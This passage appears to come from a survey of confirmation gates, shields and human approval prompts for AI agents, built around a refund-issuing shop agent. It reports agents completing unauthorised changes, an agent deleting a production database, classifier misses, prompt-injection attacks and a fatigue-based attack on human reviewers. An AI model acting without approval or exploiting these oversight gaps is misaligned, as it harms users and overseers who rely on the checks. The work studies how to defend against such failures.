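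Warning the agent helps, but not reliably. In another experiment, Santos-Grueiro altered an approval, or a fact behind it, midway through each of 36 runs per model. Notifying the agent of this reduced unauthorised completions from 25 to 1 for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 30 to 0 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, but only from 34 to 10 for Gemma 4 31B. The small Qwen2.5-7B still had 15 unauthorised completions with the notice. In 12 of these, it had sent the unauthorised change together with the preparatory step, before any notice could arrive.

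A gate can check the approval and make the refund in a single step only if one system holds both the approval and the money. Otherwise, the approval service can issue a short-lived voucher for a single refund, which the payment system uses up as it pays. A customer who withdraws while the voucher is valid may be too late to stop the refund.

### LeanGuard's rule and its proof

LeanGuard's domain rules are written in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. A permit marks a type of call as possible in principle, a requirement adds a condition, and a forbid blocks the call outright. LeanGuard admits a call c under this rule:

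allow(c) ⇔ (some permit holds) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no forbid holds) ∧ (no error occurred).

A call that nobody wrote a permit for fails the first part, so the gate denies it by default. The last part deals with missing data. Suppose a rule blocks refunds on disputed orders and the field that records disputes is empty. LeanGuard denies the refund, whereas software that read the empty field as "not disputed" would allow it.

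Conditions can also refer to the past. ONCE means that something happened earlier, for example that the agent looked up this order. PREVIOUS refers to the last relevant event. SINCE means that a condition has held without a break since an earlier event, so a customer's yes no longer counts if they then say "actually, wait". Because these operators refer only to the past, LeanGuard can evaluate them on the recorded history and doesn't have to solve a game as the hot-water tank's shield did. But it also doesn't guarantee that the agent can still finish its task.

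Sankar and colleagues prove that, for every set of rules and every situation, if LeanGuard returns "allow", the situation satisfies the formula above. They define the temporal operators independently of the program that evaluates them. Lean checks the proof once, when the developer builds the rules, so no call has to wait for a proof. The agent therefore cannot cause a change that the rules deny, provided that the adapter reports the shop's data faithfully and every consequential call passes through the gate.

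That second condition is hard to meet for an agent with broad tools, because a general command line can do almost anything, including things the shop normally does through a gated function. In tests on a security benchmark, LeanGuard stopped 5,792 calls because it couldn't determine what they would do, and almost half of them were general shell commands. Blocking shell commands preserves the guarantee but takes away one of the agent's most useful tools.

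The proof doesn't show that the rules are right, or that a customer's free-form reply was correctly recorded as a yes. A language model drafted the rules from the written policy, and people corrected the drafts. In most of the advisories that Santos-Grueiro collected, the approval covered too little or was out of date, so such a proof would have helped only if the developers had written the missing facts into the rules.

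### The cost on τ²-bench

τ²-bench keeps τ-bench's simulated customers and written domain rules, and adds telecom tasks to the retail and airline ones. In the telecom tasks, the customer also has tools for their own device, which the agent can't use and has to talk the customer through. Sankar and colleagues turned the part of the rules that a gate can check into 45 formal rules. They then ran five Qwen models, with between 0.8 and 27 billion parameters, on 278 tasks. Each model did every task once without a gate, once with a gate that only reported that the call had not run, and once with a gate that also gave the broken rule and a hint. Another call to a language model stood in for the confirmation screen and judged from the conversation whether the customer had agreed.

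Over the 2,780 runs with a gate, LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls and none of them took effect. Of these, 338 were changes to the database without the customer's confirmation, about one for every eight runs. The benchmark's own score, which does not depend on the gate's verdicts, gives the price:

| Tasks completed | No gate | Bare denial | Denial with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 73.9% | 65.3% | 66.0% |
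| Airline | 68.8% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| Telecom | 73.3% | 73.0% | 75.8% |
| All | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |

The overall loss with bare denials is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007), while the smaller loss with feedback could be (p = 0.21). But the loss in retail, the domain closest to the refund agent, was larger than average, at about 8 points. In a separate test of one model on the official test tasks, with four runs of each, the drop in retail was even larger, from 86.9% to 75.0%.

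It is unclear how much of this loss comes from confirmation, because Sankar and colleagues did not run a gate with only the confirmation rule. Of the 1,613 calls that LeanGuard denied for breaking a rule, 185 needed the customer's approval, while most of the others needed a different tool, different arguments or an earlier step such as identifying the customer. A retail rule allowing only one modification per order, which is stricter than the benchmark's own rule, stopped 158 calls. Confirmation alone would therefore probably prevent fewer tasks from being completed. However, the simulated customers were there to answer, and some real customers would leave, so their tasks would go unfinished.

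Feedback mainly helps agents that would otherwise keep trying. After a denial without feedback, the agent's next attempt was the same call, which the gate denied again, 30% of the time, compared with 22% with feedback. Feedback also raised the share of denied actions that agents later got through by meeting the missing requirement, from 5.5% to 9.1%. Both shares are low partly because many denied actions should never have gone ahead.

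Sankar and colleagues also tested whether software could correct the call itself. They searched for a small change to the arguments that would make the call comply with the rules, and found one for 88 of the 252 calls that had failed because of their arguments, usually within milliseconds. Most of these corrections sent a refund back to the original payment method. The search ran only on recorded conversations, so no agent has used its results. In live use, a corrected refund would need a new confirmation, because the customer agreed to the old arguments.

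The recorded confirmations were the least reliable part of the gate. A language model that reviewed the conversations flagged 182 executed calls in the runs with a gate. In 71 of these, the gate had a matching confirmation on record, but the reviewer found no proper consent in the conversation. The reviewer made mistakes, but the simulated screen did too. In one case it recorded an approval without the customer's payment limit. A real button would avoid most of these errors, as long as the screen next to it shows the limit.

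### When nobody can answer

Sankar and colleagues also tested LeanGuard on DTap, a benchmark that attacks agents with malicious instructions, either directly in the request or hidden in the material the agent reads. The agents could read the customer's records and public data, but they had no permission to change anything and no way to obtain a confirmation. With LeanGuard, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the completion rate for harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%.

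When nobody can answer, the gate blocks every action that needs confirmation. The telecom tasks rarely required a change, and their completion rate was 75.1% before the gate was added and 75.3% after. In travel, finance and legal work, the agents completed no harmless tasks. The medical tasks somewhat distort the average, because the gate blocked patient registration and almost everything that followed. Without them, completion fell from 60.2% to 24.3%. The agents also lacked general permission to write, so a gate that allows minor changes without confirmation would prevent fewer tasks from being completed.

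The security figures have the same weakness as the completion figures. A gate that blocks every change also blocks every harmful one, so the results don't show how well LeanGuard separates good changes from bad. Even so, 289 attacks succeeded without the gate admitting any call that changed anything, because the harm was in what the agent wrote, such as a false bill amount or a manipulated diagnosis.

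A developer whose users are often away has to decide what the agent does when a confirmation request goes unanswered. If the action went ahead after a timeout, there would be no hand-back point when nobody is watching. Approvals collected in advance can expire before the agent uses them, since LeanGuard's rules for DTap require a confirmation for sensitive changes to be no more than ten minutes old. An agent that works overnight therefore has to wait or do something else.

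A blocked agent can do something else if the developer has prepared an alternative. Santos-Grueiro gave coding agents instructions that named a test server as a fallback, then secretly withdrew their permission to publish to the real server. After the gate refused, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 published to the test server in 11 of 12 runs and published nothing in the other. For the online shop, a similar fallback would be a list of prepared refunds that customers can confirm in the morning.

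### Turning a blocked call into a question

If a gate only blocks refunds, the agent can still reread the order indefinitely. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by adding duties to the prohibitions. It is for workflows with a written manual, such as booking business trips. One example rule requires the agent to check the distance before booking anything, and a duty requires it to complete a booking before it stops.

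Language models translate the manual into formal rules once, in advance. MENTOR then solves the kind of game used for shields to identify unsafe and progressing tool calls in every situation. An unsafe call would break a rule immediately or make a later violation unavoidable. A progressing call brings the agent closer to fulfilling an open duty. MENTOR blocks unsafe calls but allows safe ones that make no progress. The agent's signal that it has finished also counts as a call, and MENTOR refuses it while a duty is open, up to a preset number of calls.

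MENTOR can deliver its verdicts as text that gives the agent the reason the call failed and the call to make next. If the developer has access to the model's probabilities, MENTOR can also act on tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model writes one at a time. It sets to zero the probability of any token that can lead only to an unsafe tool. It adds a bonus of η × b to tokens that continue a progressing call, where η is a constant and b starts at 1 and rises with each step in which the agent does not make that call. Then it rescales the probabilities.

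This example assumes that the refund agent asks the customer through a tool call and that each tool's name is a single token. The starting probabilities are the same as in the masking example, where masking only the refund left the agent asking just 27% of the time. If η is 0.1, the probability of asking rises to about 55% in the first step, 68% in the second and 83% in the fifth. The chance that the agent reads the order five times in a row drops from 21% to about 0.1%.

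Anand and colleagues measured how often an agent completed a task in line with the manual in all five of five attempts. This is a strict standard, since an agent that succeeds 80% of the time would pass only about a third of such tests if its attempts were independent. On 51 banking tasks from the benchmark AgentOrca, the results were:

| Model | No shield | Text | Token masking |
|---|---|---|---|
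| Llama 3.1 | 0% | 76% | 43% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 80% | 63% |
| Gemma 4 | 33% | 80% | 67% |
| Qwen3.6 | 82% | 90% | 84% |

Text also did better than token masking on the benchmark's healthcare tasks. The exception was Llama 3.1 on a second benchmark, MANTRA, where the model sometimes failed to act on the written advice and token masking raised its results from 5–20% to 30–60%. Two of MANTRA's four domains, retail and airline, are adapted from τ²-bench. With text only, GPT-5.4 mini improved from 21% to 40% in retail and from 34% to 61% in airline. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained less, going from 23% to 26% in retail and from 55% to 64% in airline.

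These gains may not carry over to confirmation. Anand and colleagues state that MENTOR doesn't apply when the agent has to interact with people, as in the original τ²-bench. A rule requiring the agent to ask for confirmation would fit the method, but a rule requiring it to get a yes would fail, as it does with shields.

### Enforcing the order while the model writes

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which also intervenes before a tool call is complete. A developer writes rules such as "before the agent reads an order, it must have identified the customer who owns it". As the model writes a call, Agent-C reads the tool's name and arguments, adds the call to the record of earlier actions, and translates the record and the rules into a logical formula. A solver determines whether any continuation of the record could still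 satisfy the rules. If not, Agent-C deletes the call back to the tool's name and has the model write another.

This procedure needs access to the model's internal probabilities. For a model available only through a company's interface, Agent-C must discard the whole call and prompt the model again. This uses more text and seems to work slightly less well. With Qwen3-8B on retail tasks, the task success rate was 36.5% instead of 42.1%. Kamath and colleagues prove for both versions that if the record satisfied the rules before a call, it still satisfies them after any call that Agent-C returns.

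They tested it on the original τ-bench. With Agent-C, every model followed the formal rules in 100% of runs, in line with the proof. Their measure of task success counts a run only if the agent completed the task and also followed the rules. In the retail tasks:

| Model | Followed the rules, no gate | Task success, no gate | Task success, Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 23.5% | 11.3% | 42.1% |
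| Qwen3-32B | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5 | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |

The airline results also rose, from 17.3% to 35.8% for Qwen3-32B and from 42.0% to 43.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Scoring may explain much of why Agent-C appears to raise task success and LeanGuard appears to lower it. An ungated agent that completes a return without permission can score full marks on Sankar and colleagues' test and zero on Kamath and colleagues'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke the rules in 7% of its retail runs without Agent-C and gained 4 points with it. The whole gain could come from tasks it had previously completed in a forbidden way. The same is possible in every row of the table, because the gain is always smaller than the share of runs that broke the rules. A shop that would have to reverse an unapproved refund should prefer the stricter measure. Neither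 measure alone shows whether the gate helps the model solve more tasks.

Agent-C's 100% result also overstates how strictly it enforces confirmation. Kamath and colleagues gave the agent an extra tool, action_confirmed, which only records that the user has approved. The rules can require this call before a return or a cancellation, but the model decides when to make it. A model under pressure to finish the task could make the call without asking the user, and Agent-C would allow the return because the calls were in the right order. Recording approval through a confirmation screen, as in LeanGuard's design, would close this gap without changing the rest of the method.

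Agent-C raised the average time Qwen3-32B took on a harmless task from 333 to 480 seconds. Santos-Grueiro's gate, which only checks finished calls against stored approvals, added less than a millisecond on average. The customer will usually take longer to answer than either check takes to run.

### What deployed products ask

Most products leave these formal methods out. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, reviewed 21 deployed agent systems as of April 2026, mostly coding assistants and platforms for building agents. Fifteen can stop while running and ask the user for approval. They differ in what triggers the question:

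| Trigger | Examples |
|---|---|
| Any action | Claude Code in its default mode, Gemini CLI in its restricted mode |
| An action that reaches outside a sandbox | Codex, GitHub Copilot's agent mode, Claude Code with its sandbox on |
| An estimated risk above a threshold | Cursor |
| A match with a list of dangerous patterns | Claude Code's blocklist |
| Rules that the user has set | Claude Code's permission tiers, Copilot CLI |
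| Low confidence on the agent's part | Microsoft Agent Framework |

A sandbox is a closed-off environment in which the agent can work without affecting anything outside. Its boundary is a convenient trigger for confirmation because the software only has to detect that an action crosses it, not interpret the action. According to Wang and colleagues, Anthropic reports that the sandbox reduced the number of prompts in Claude Code by 84%. But a sandbox protects only what lies outside its boundary. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database during a development task because the sandbox's settings gave the agent write access to the live system.

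The simplest confirmation prompts, such as those for ChatGPT Actions, accept only a yes or a no. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, also lets the user edit the action before approving it, and Devin, a coding agent, takes comments on its plan. These options suit a hand-back point better because the user can change the decision instead of only stopping it. An edit changes what the user has approved, so the gate has to tie the approval to the edited version. Santos-Grueiro found that LangChain's standard approval component matches approvals to waiting calls by their position in the list. OpenAI's toolkit for agents ties the decision to a fingerprint of the arguments instead.

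Products also differ in what they show the user. By default, ChatGPT Actions and Manus ask for permission with hardly any context. Claude Code shows file edits as a comparison of old and new text, but it shows commands in raw form, which most people other than programmers can't judge. Users haven't consented to anything the prompt leaves out, even if the software treats the whole call as approved. Several OpenClaw advisories describe this fault, in which the user approved the displayed command but the product ran a different program or arguments that the display had omitted.

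In these products, users most commonly answer yes or no, and the software can remember the answer, as with Claude Code's "always allow". LeanGuard requires each approval to be used only once. A remembered yes drops that limit, and each one widens what the agent may do without asking. Santos-Grueiro's scheme can allow standing approvals if the software records their exact scope and derives a new approval from it for every action. A customer could then approve all refunds up to $20 to the original card, and the gate would still stop one for $21. Separately, people may not read the prompts that remain. Copilot CLI's "YOLO" mode and Cursor's Auto-Run let users skip every approval, which leaves only the sandbox, if there is one, and any check-ins the agent has learned to make.

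## Does the person at the checkpoint really decide?

A confirmation gate can guarantee that the user was asked before the action ran, but not that the user thought about the answer. Most of the evidence on whether people think before answering comes from coding agents, whose users see far more prompts than a shop's customers would.

### What users approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approved 97% of permission prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks.

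A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because if 97% of commands are harmless, a perfectly careful user approves 97% of them. When Claude Code presented a plan before starting work, users rejected it 39% of the time. They evidently do push back on some dialogues, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with, such as a design they don't like. Testing whether users notice a dangerous command requires showing them one.

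### The planted command

Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers recruited by a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

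The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, an automated classifier that reviews actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that it had allowed, so both stopped 137 and neither stopped 110. Requiring approval from both would have raised the number blocked from 937 to just 943.

The testers also got worse over time, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This is usually called approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading prompts after seeing many of them. But fatigue can't explain why testers approved five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. Part of the decline may also reflect which testers reached 50 prompts, since those who click through quickly get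 there sooner.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and it has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. The testers had no projects of their own at stake, which probably made them less attentive than someone guarding a company's live database. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how careful professionals perform. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, on which a classifier that blocked everything would score 100%. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, also reports how often the classifier blocks harmless actions, using data from the company's own staff. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped its instructions.

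People did much better in an independent study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. The prompts were in plain language, there were only 18 of them, and more than a third should have been refused, so participants had good reason to keep reading.

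However, the two rates measure different things. In Yan's study, 30 of 34 participants approved a call to the airport that nobody had requested. The study counts this as a failure to block overreach, but the participants may have made a real decision because they thought the call was a good idea.

### What replaced the prompts

On August 14, 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and Team plans. Claude Code still reads files and edits most project files without any check. Shell commands and most other actions go to a classifier, a second language model that receives the user's messages and Claude's tool calls. It doesn't receive Claude's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or tool results, which might contain an attacker's instructions. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and tries to find a safer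 alternative. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

According to Anthropic's current documentation, auto mode is now the default on every plan for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor, except in organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for health data. Users can't change the thresholds of three and twenty, and approving the action in the fallback prompt turns auto mode back on. Runs without a user present usually have no such prompt, so the blocked action doesn't run and Claude continues the task.

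Users can still create their own checkpoints. An "ask" rule forces a prompt whenever a command matches it, for example before every upload of code. An instruction in the conversation, such as "wait until I review before deploying", is weaker. The classifier treats it as a reason to block deployments, but it rereads the conversation at every check, so the block can be lost if the instruction disappears when Claude Code condenses a long session.

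Outside tests of the classifier have produced worse results than Anthropic's. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested an early version with requests that left the target or the acceptable risk unclear. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that exceeded the user's authorisation. More than a third of all the actions that changed something were edits to project files, which bypass the classifier, but it also missed 70.3% of the violations among the actions it did check. The requests were deliberately hard, and Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier.

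Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, versus 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves, and someone about to change a live database may well prefer manual approval, so riskier work could account for some of the gap.

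### Is this still a hand-back point?

For most actions, auto mode is not a hand-back point. When the classifier allows an action, the user isn't consulted, and when it blocks one, Claude usually tries something else. Auto mode is closer to a shield, with a language model's judgement in place of the formal specification. The fallback prompt is a hand-back point, but a run of refusals triggers it, regardless of the decision's importance. If the classifier wrongly allows a deletion, the user is never asked about it. Only the "ask" rules and a few built-in prompts, such as the one for commands that would erase a home directory, give the user specific decisions selected in advance.

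How much this matters depends on what the prompt is for. If it is meant to catch dangerous commands, the tester study suggests that a classifier does this better. But a refund also needs the customer's consent, and no classifier can work out whether the customer would rather have a replacement. Judging consent was also the problem in most of the misses examined in Anthropic's own error analysis, where the classifier had detected the danger but mistaken something the user had said for permission. One user had asked Claude to "clean up the PR", a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as consent to overwrite the code's recorded history.

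People who want agents to ask fewer questions can point to how experienced users behave. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while highly experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that they had moved from approving each step to watching and intervening, and it advises against rules that require a person to approve every action.

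Watching an agent works for mistakes that somebody can undo. Once a refund has gone out, an interruption or a final check is too late. According to *When Should Users Check?* (2025), most agents at the time ran from start to finish and let users inspect only the result. A later review of a coding agent's work may not reveal what happened, because, as *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out, the effects of its actions may never appear in the code. These are reasons to keep a person involved in irreversible steps. Anthropic partly accepts this argument and still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

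The two positions are compatible if the gate asks only about irreversible effects. That would change the number of prompts enormously.

### From 250 prompts to two

In a sample of almost a million tool calls by agents built on Anthropic's models, 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as an email to a customer. Claude made these classifications, so the figure is rough. In an invented session of 250 calls, it would mean 250 × 0.008 = 2 irreversible ones. If reading a prompt properly takes 30 seconds, the gates compare as follows:

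| What the gate covers | Prompts | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Every call | 250 | 2 hours 5 minutes |
| Irreversible calls only | 2 | 1 minute |
| Irreversible calls, with 5% false alarms | about 14 | 7 minutes |

Nobody will spend two hours reading prompts in one session, so a gate on every call encourages people to approve calls without reading the prompts. The last row shows how much depends on the software that picks out the irreversible calls. With a false alarm rate of 5%, it flags about 12 of the 248 harmless calls, so about six out of seven prompts are needless. If the software misses one irreversible call in ten, about 19% of sessions with two such calls will include at least one that runs without a prompt.

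The reduction is smaller for the refund agent. A conversation might take ten calls, one of them a refund, so the narrower gate requires one confirmation instead of ten.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models why extra questions can make an agent less safe. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a capacity of C prompts and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further prompt, down to a minimum of 20%:

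r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C)), where n is the number of prompts so far.

With a reviewer capacity of 25 prompts and a set of 125 difficult actions, requiring confirmation for every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Requiring it for only the riskiest 64% reduced this to 42%. Attackers could exploit the same weakness by placing 50 harmless actions before a malicious one. If the gate requires confirmation for 88% of routine actions, the reviewer gets 44 prompts first, 19 more than they can handle, so the malicious action has about a 40% chance of approval. If it requires confirmation for 26%, the reviewer gets only 13 and is still alert when the malicious action arrives.

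Turan assumed the fatigue curve and didn't fit it to data from real people, so the numbers are only illustrative. Cutting prompts helps only if dangerous actions still trigger them. The software that scored the risks was poor at separating dangerous actions from safe ones, so even in this model the best gate requires confirmation for nearly two thirds of the actions.

Yan's results are another reason for caution. In one group, a model approved eight of the 18 actions on its own and left ten to the participants, including all seven that overstepped the task. These participants blocked 53.9% of the seven, no more than those who saw all 18 prompts. Another group set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and, when prompted, approved 66.8% of the overreaching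 actions, compared with 40.3% in the group that reviewed every action individually. The last comparison isn't quite fair, since the rules determined which actions produced a prompt. All the groups nevertheless reported feeling in control. A session of 18 actions may be too short for fewer prompts to show a benefit, but asking less often did not by itself make participants stricter.

### What the prompt should show

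Users cannot answer some approval prompts well, however carefully they read them. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of "make clean", a common command that usually removes temporary build files but can delete source code, depending on a file of instructions in the project. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents with files and found that user review contributed to 105. Users had approved actions automatically in 80 of these, and the prompt was uninformative in 31, with some reports in both groups. Wang and colleagues found that most approval prompts in deployed products show only the raw command. Plans contain much more information, which may be one reason Claude Code's users reject so many of them.

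Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, first runs each command in a copy of the workspace, without network access, and lists what changed. A language model then reads the list and decides whether to keep the result or restore the old state. They tested it on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool destroyed a file, each paired with a version in which the tool was harmless. Without the list, the approving model blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions, and 17.6% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm. With the list, it blocked 1.0% of the harmless versions, and 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. The approver was a language model, but a person who sees only the command lacks the same information.

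A refund can't be tested with a trial run, because a payment that has left the shop can't be rolled back. The prompt therefore has to explain the consequence using information the software already has, often including earlier steps. Suppose a customer returns a laptop and then a charger from the same discounted bundle. "Refund $40 for the charger?" is accurate but unhelpful if the two returns together cancel the discount and the customer will get only $12.

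Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested prompts for such cases. In one scenario, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and, several steps later, asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so nothing in the request itself looks wrong. Their interface repeats the user's original restriction, shows the exact action and states its combined effect with the earlier steps, with links to the recorded events. A separate monitor produces that statement, ignoring the agent's own account of what it did.

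The study had 80 volunteers, 20 for each of four interfaces, who made 12 decisions each:

| Interface | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact arguments added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Restriction and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| Same facts, combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

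Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Stating the consequence added 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but that gain is uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point deterioration. There was no gain for violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where people approved 7 of 30 with either of the last two interfaces. Half of the requests were malicious, so the volunteers had reason to be suspicious. Users who see one bad request in a thousand will probably read less carefully. The better prompt also takes 33 seconds to answer, twice as long as the short one, and people are more likely to spend that time when they have two prompts to read than when they have 250.

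Hossain and colleagues also suggest dividing the work between the monitor and a person. With the monitor used as a gate, without human help, one agent carried out a forbidden action in 6 of 120 runs, down from 52, while the number of completed legitimate tasks fell from 104 to 100. The gate also blocked every action for which the monitor lacked evidence, and they propose sending those cases to a person instead, with a note on what is missing. A summary can be wrong, though, and they didn't test whether people notice when it is.

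### Testing the reviewer

A company can check whether its reviewers still make the decisions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting known errors in the agent's output and counting how many the reviewer catches, much as Anthropic did with its testers. It also recommends tracking how often reviewers disagree with the agent. A falling rate can mean that reviewers have stopped checking carefully or that the agent has improved, and the planted errors help to tell which. Reviewers with a target for cases per hour lose time whenever they read a prompt properly. The paper advises companies to drop such targets and reward careful review.

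This works for employees, but a shop can hardly test its customers' attention by sending them false refund requests. It could instead count how many customers complain about a refund soon after confirming it. A high count would suggest that the confirmation screen doesn't make clear what they are agreeing to.

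## What does the agent fail to learn when the pause is imposed?

An agent that issues refunds can work behind a confirmation gate for months without learning the rule the gate enforces. Nobody notices, because no unapproved refund goes out. The failure to learn becomes visible only when the gate is missing, for example because a developer adds a tool outside it or a user switches approvals off. Several research groups have studied this by training game-playing agents and drones behind a shield or mask and then removing it.

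### What the training data leaves out

As the masking example showed, the agent never tries a masked refund, so the refund's score gets no update. Masking also weakens the internal features that the network derives from the conversation and uses to compute the scores. If a mask already separates conversations with a yes from those without one, training puts little pressure on the network to learn features that separate them.

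*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* measured this in Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions. Some of these, such as descending a staircase, are possible in only a few places. Networks trained with masks hardly distinguished states where such an action was possible from states where it wasn't. Their features in the two kinds of state had a correlation of about 0.8 to 1.0.

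Replacing the forbidden action loses information in another way. The agent does propose the refund, but the reward it receives comes from the substitute. Suppose a shield replaces every premature refund with a question to the customer, and the learning algorithm records the proposal together with the reward that the question earned. In a policy gradient method, the average update to the score of action i is

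π(i) · (Q(i) − V),

where Q(i) is the return the agent can expect after proposing i, and V is the average of these returns under the current policy. Take the same starting probabilities as in the masking example, and say that asking is worth 1 and rereading the order 0.9, because it wastes time:

| | Refund (becomes "ask") | Read | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Expected return | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
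| Average update | +0.0096 | −0.0101 | +0.0005 |

The refund's score rises 20 times as fast as the question's only because the agent already proposes refunds 20 times as often. Training makes the agent more likely to propose a refund without asking. The shield turns each of these proposals into a well-timed question, but if somebody removes the shield, the refunds go out.

Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) study this effect for projection in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* and call it action aliasing. Under a $50 cap on refunds, proposals of $80 and $200 both become $50 and earn the same reward, so nothing pushes the agent back towards the cap. When the correction is part of the environment, as with a confirmation gate in the scaffold, the learner has to work out from the rewards that the two proposals are equivalent. When it is part of the policy, the gradient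 vanishes in the direction that would bring the proposal closer to the cap. In their experiments, agents with the correction in the policy suffered more, but they caught up once suitable penalties were added.

### Crediting a corrected action

When a shield replaces an action, the learner can credit the executed action with the reward it earned. Deciding what to do about the proposed action is harder, and Alshiekh and colleagues discuss two options.

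One option is to give the proposal the same reward as its replacement. The agent then has no reason to avoid forbidden actions, and the best policy it finds can easily include them. In Q-learning, which estimates a value for each action and picks the highest, the premature refund and the question end up with equal values, so a tie-break decides between them. This does no harm while the shield is on, because the agent ends up asking the question either way.

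The other answer is to punish the proposal. The agent learns that proposing a refund was wrong in this state without ever issuing an unapproved one. But Alshiekh and colleagues point out that this doesn't guarantee that the final policy will avoid forbidden actions. The agent may have reached some kinds of conversation too rarely for the punishment to have had an effect. They conclude that the shield has to stay on after training in both cases.

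Krasowski and colleagues list four options in their survey, including recording only the proposed action or only the executed one. If the algorithm records only the executed action, the premature refund never appears in the training data, and the agent learns as little about it as it would under a mask.

Punishing blocked proposals can work with a smaller penalty than the fines for skipped questions discussed at the start. Those fines had to be large because reviewers missed most of the skipped questions. A gate catches every proposal it covers and stops the refund from running, so the agent gains nothing by skipping the question. If the gate then asks the customer anyway, a premature proposal is worth 0.85 − P and asking first is worth 0.85, so in principle any penalty P above zero is enough to make asking first the better choice.

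Penalties can still distort what the agent learns about the task. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments, a robot had to visit two regions of a grid while another robot circled the centre. The only version of the agent that found the shortest route ranked three actions at each step, let the shield pick the highest-ranked safe one, and received no penalties. The versions with penalties settled on a worse route.

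### Taking the shield away

Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, went back to two-player Snake to find out whether an agent can learn safe behaviour from a shield. They trained four agents for 270,000 steps each, with a reward of 100 for winning and a loss of 100 for losing, which encouraged risky attempts to cut off the other snake. One agent trained without a shield. Another had a shield that blocked risky moves without comment. The remaining two also lost 100 points for every blocked move, one behind a strict shield that blocked any move with more than a 1% risk of a collision, the other behind a lenient shield with a limit of 50%. Each agent then played 1,000 games with the strict shield and 1,000 with none:

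| Training | Wins with a shield | Wins without a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 913 | 870 |
| Shield, no penalty | 906 | 698 |
| Strict shield, penalty of 100 | 919 | 776 |
| Lenient shield, penalty of 100 | 925 | 741 |

With the shield on, the four agents perform almost identically. Without it, the agent that had learned from its own collisions won most often, and the penalties made up less than half of the difference. A gap of almost 100 wins in 1,000 games is too large to be luck in the games, but the table has only one figure per training method, so luck in training could explain some of it.

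Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalties worked poorly because they came too early. The shield penalizes the agent for a move that could lead to a collision several moves later, while the unshielded agent loses points for the move that causes the crash, which is easier to learn from. This explanation would not apply to refunds, where the blocked call is itself the violation, so a refund agent may learn more from penalties than the snakes did.

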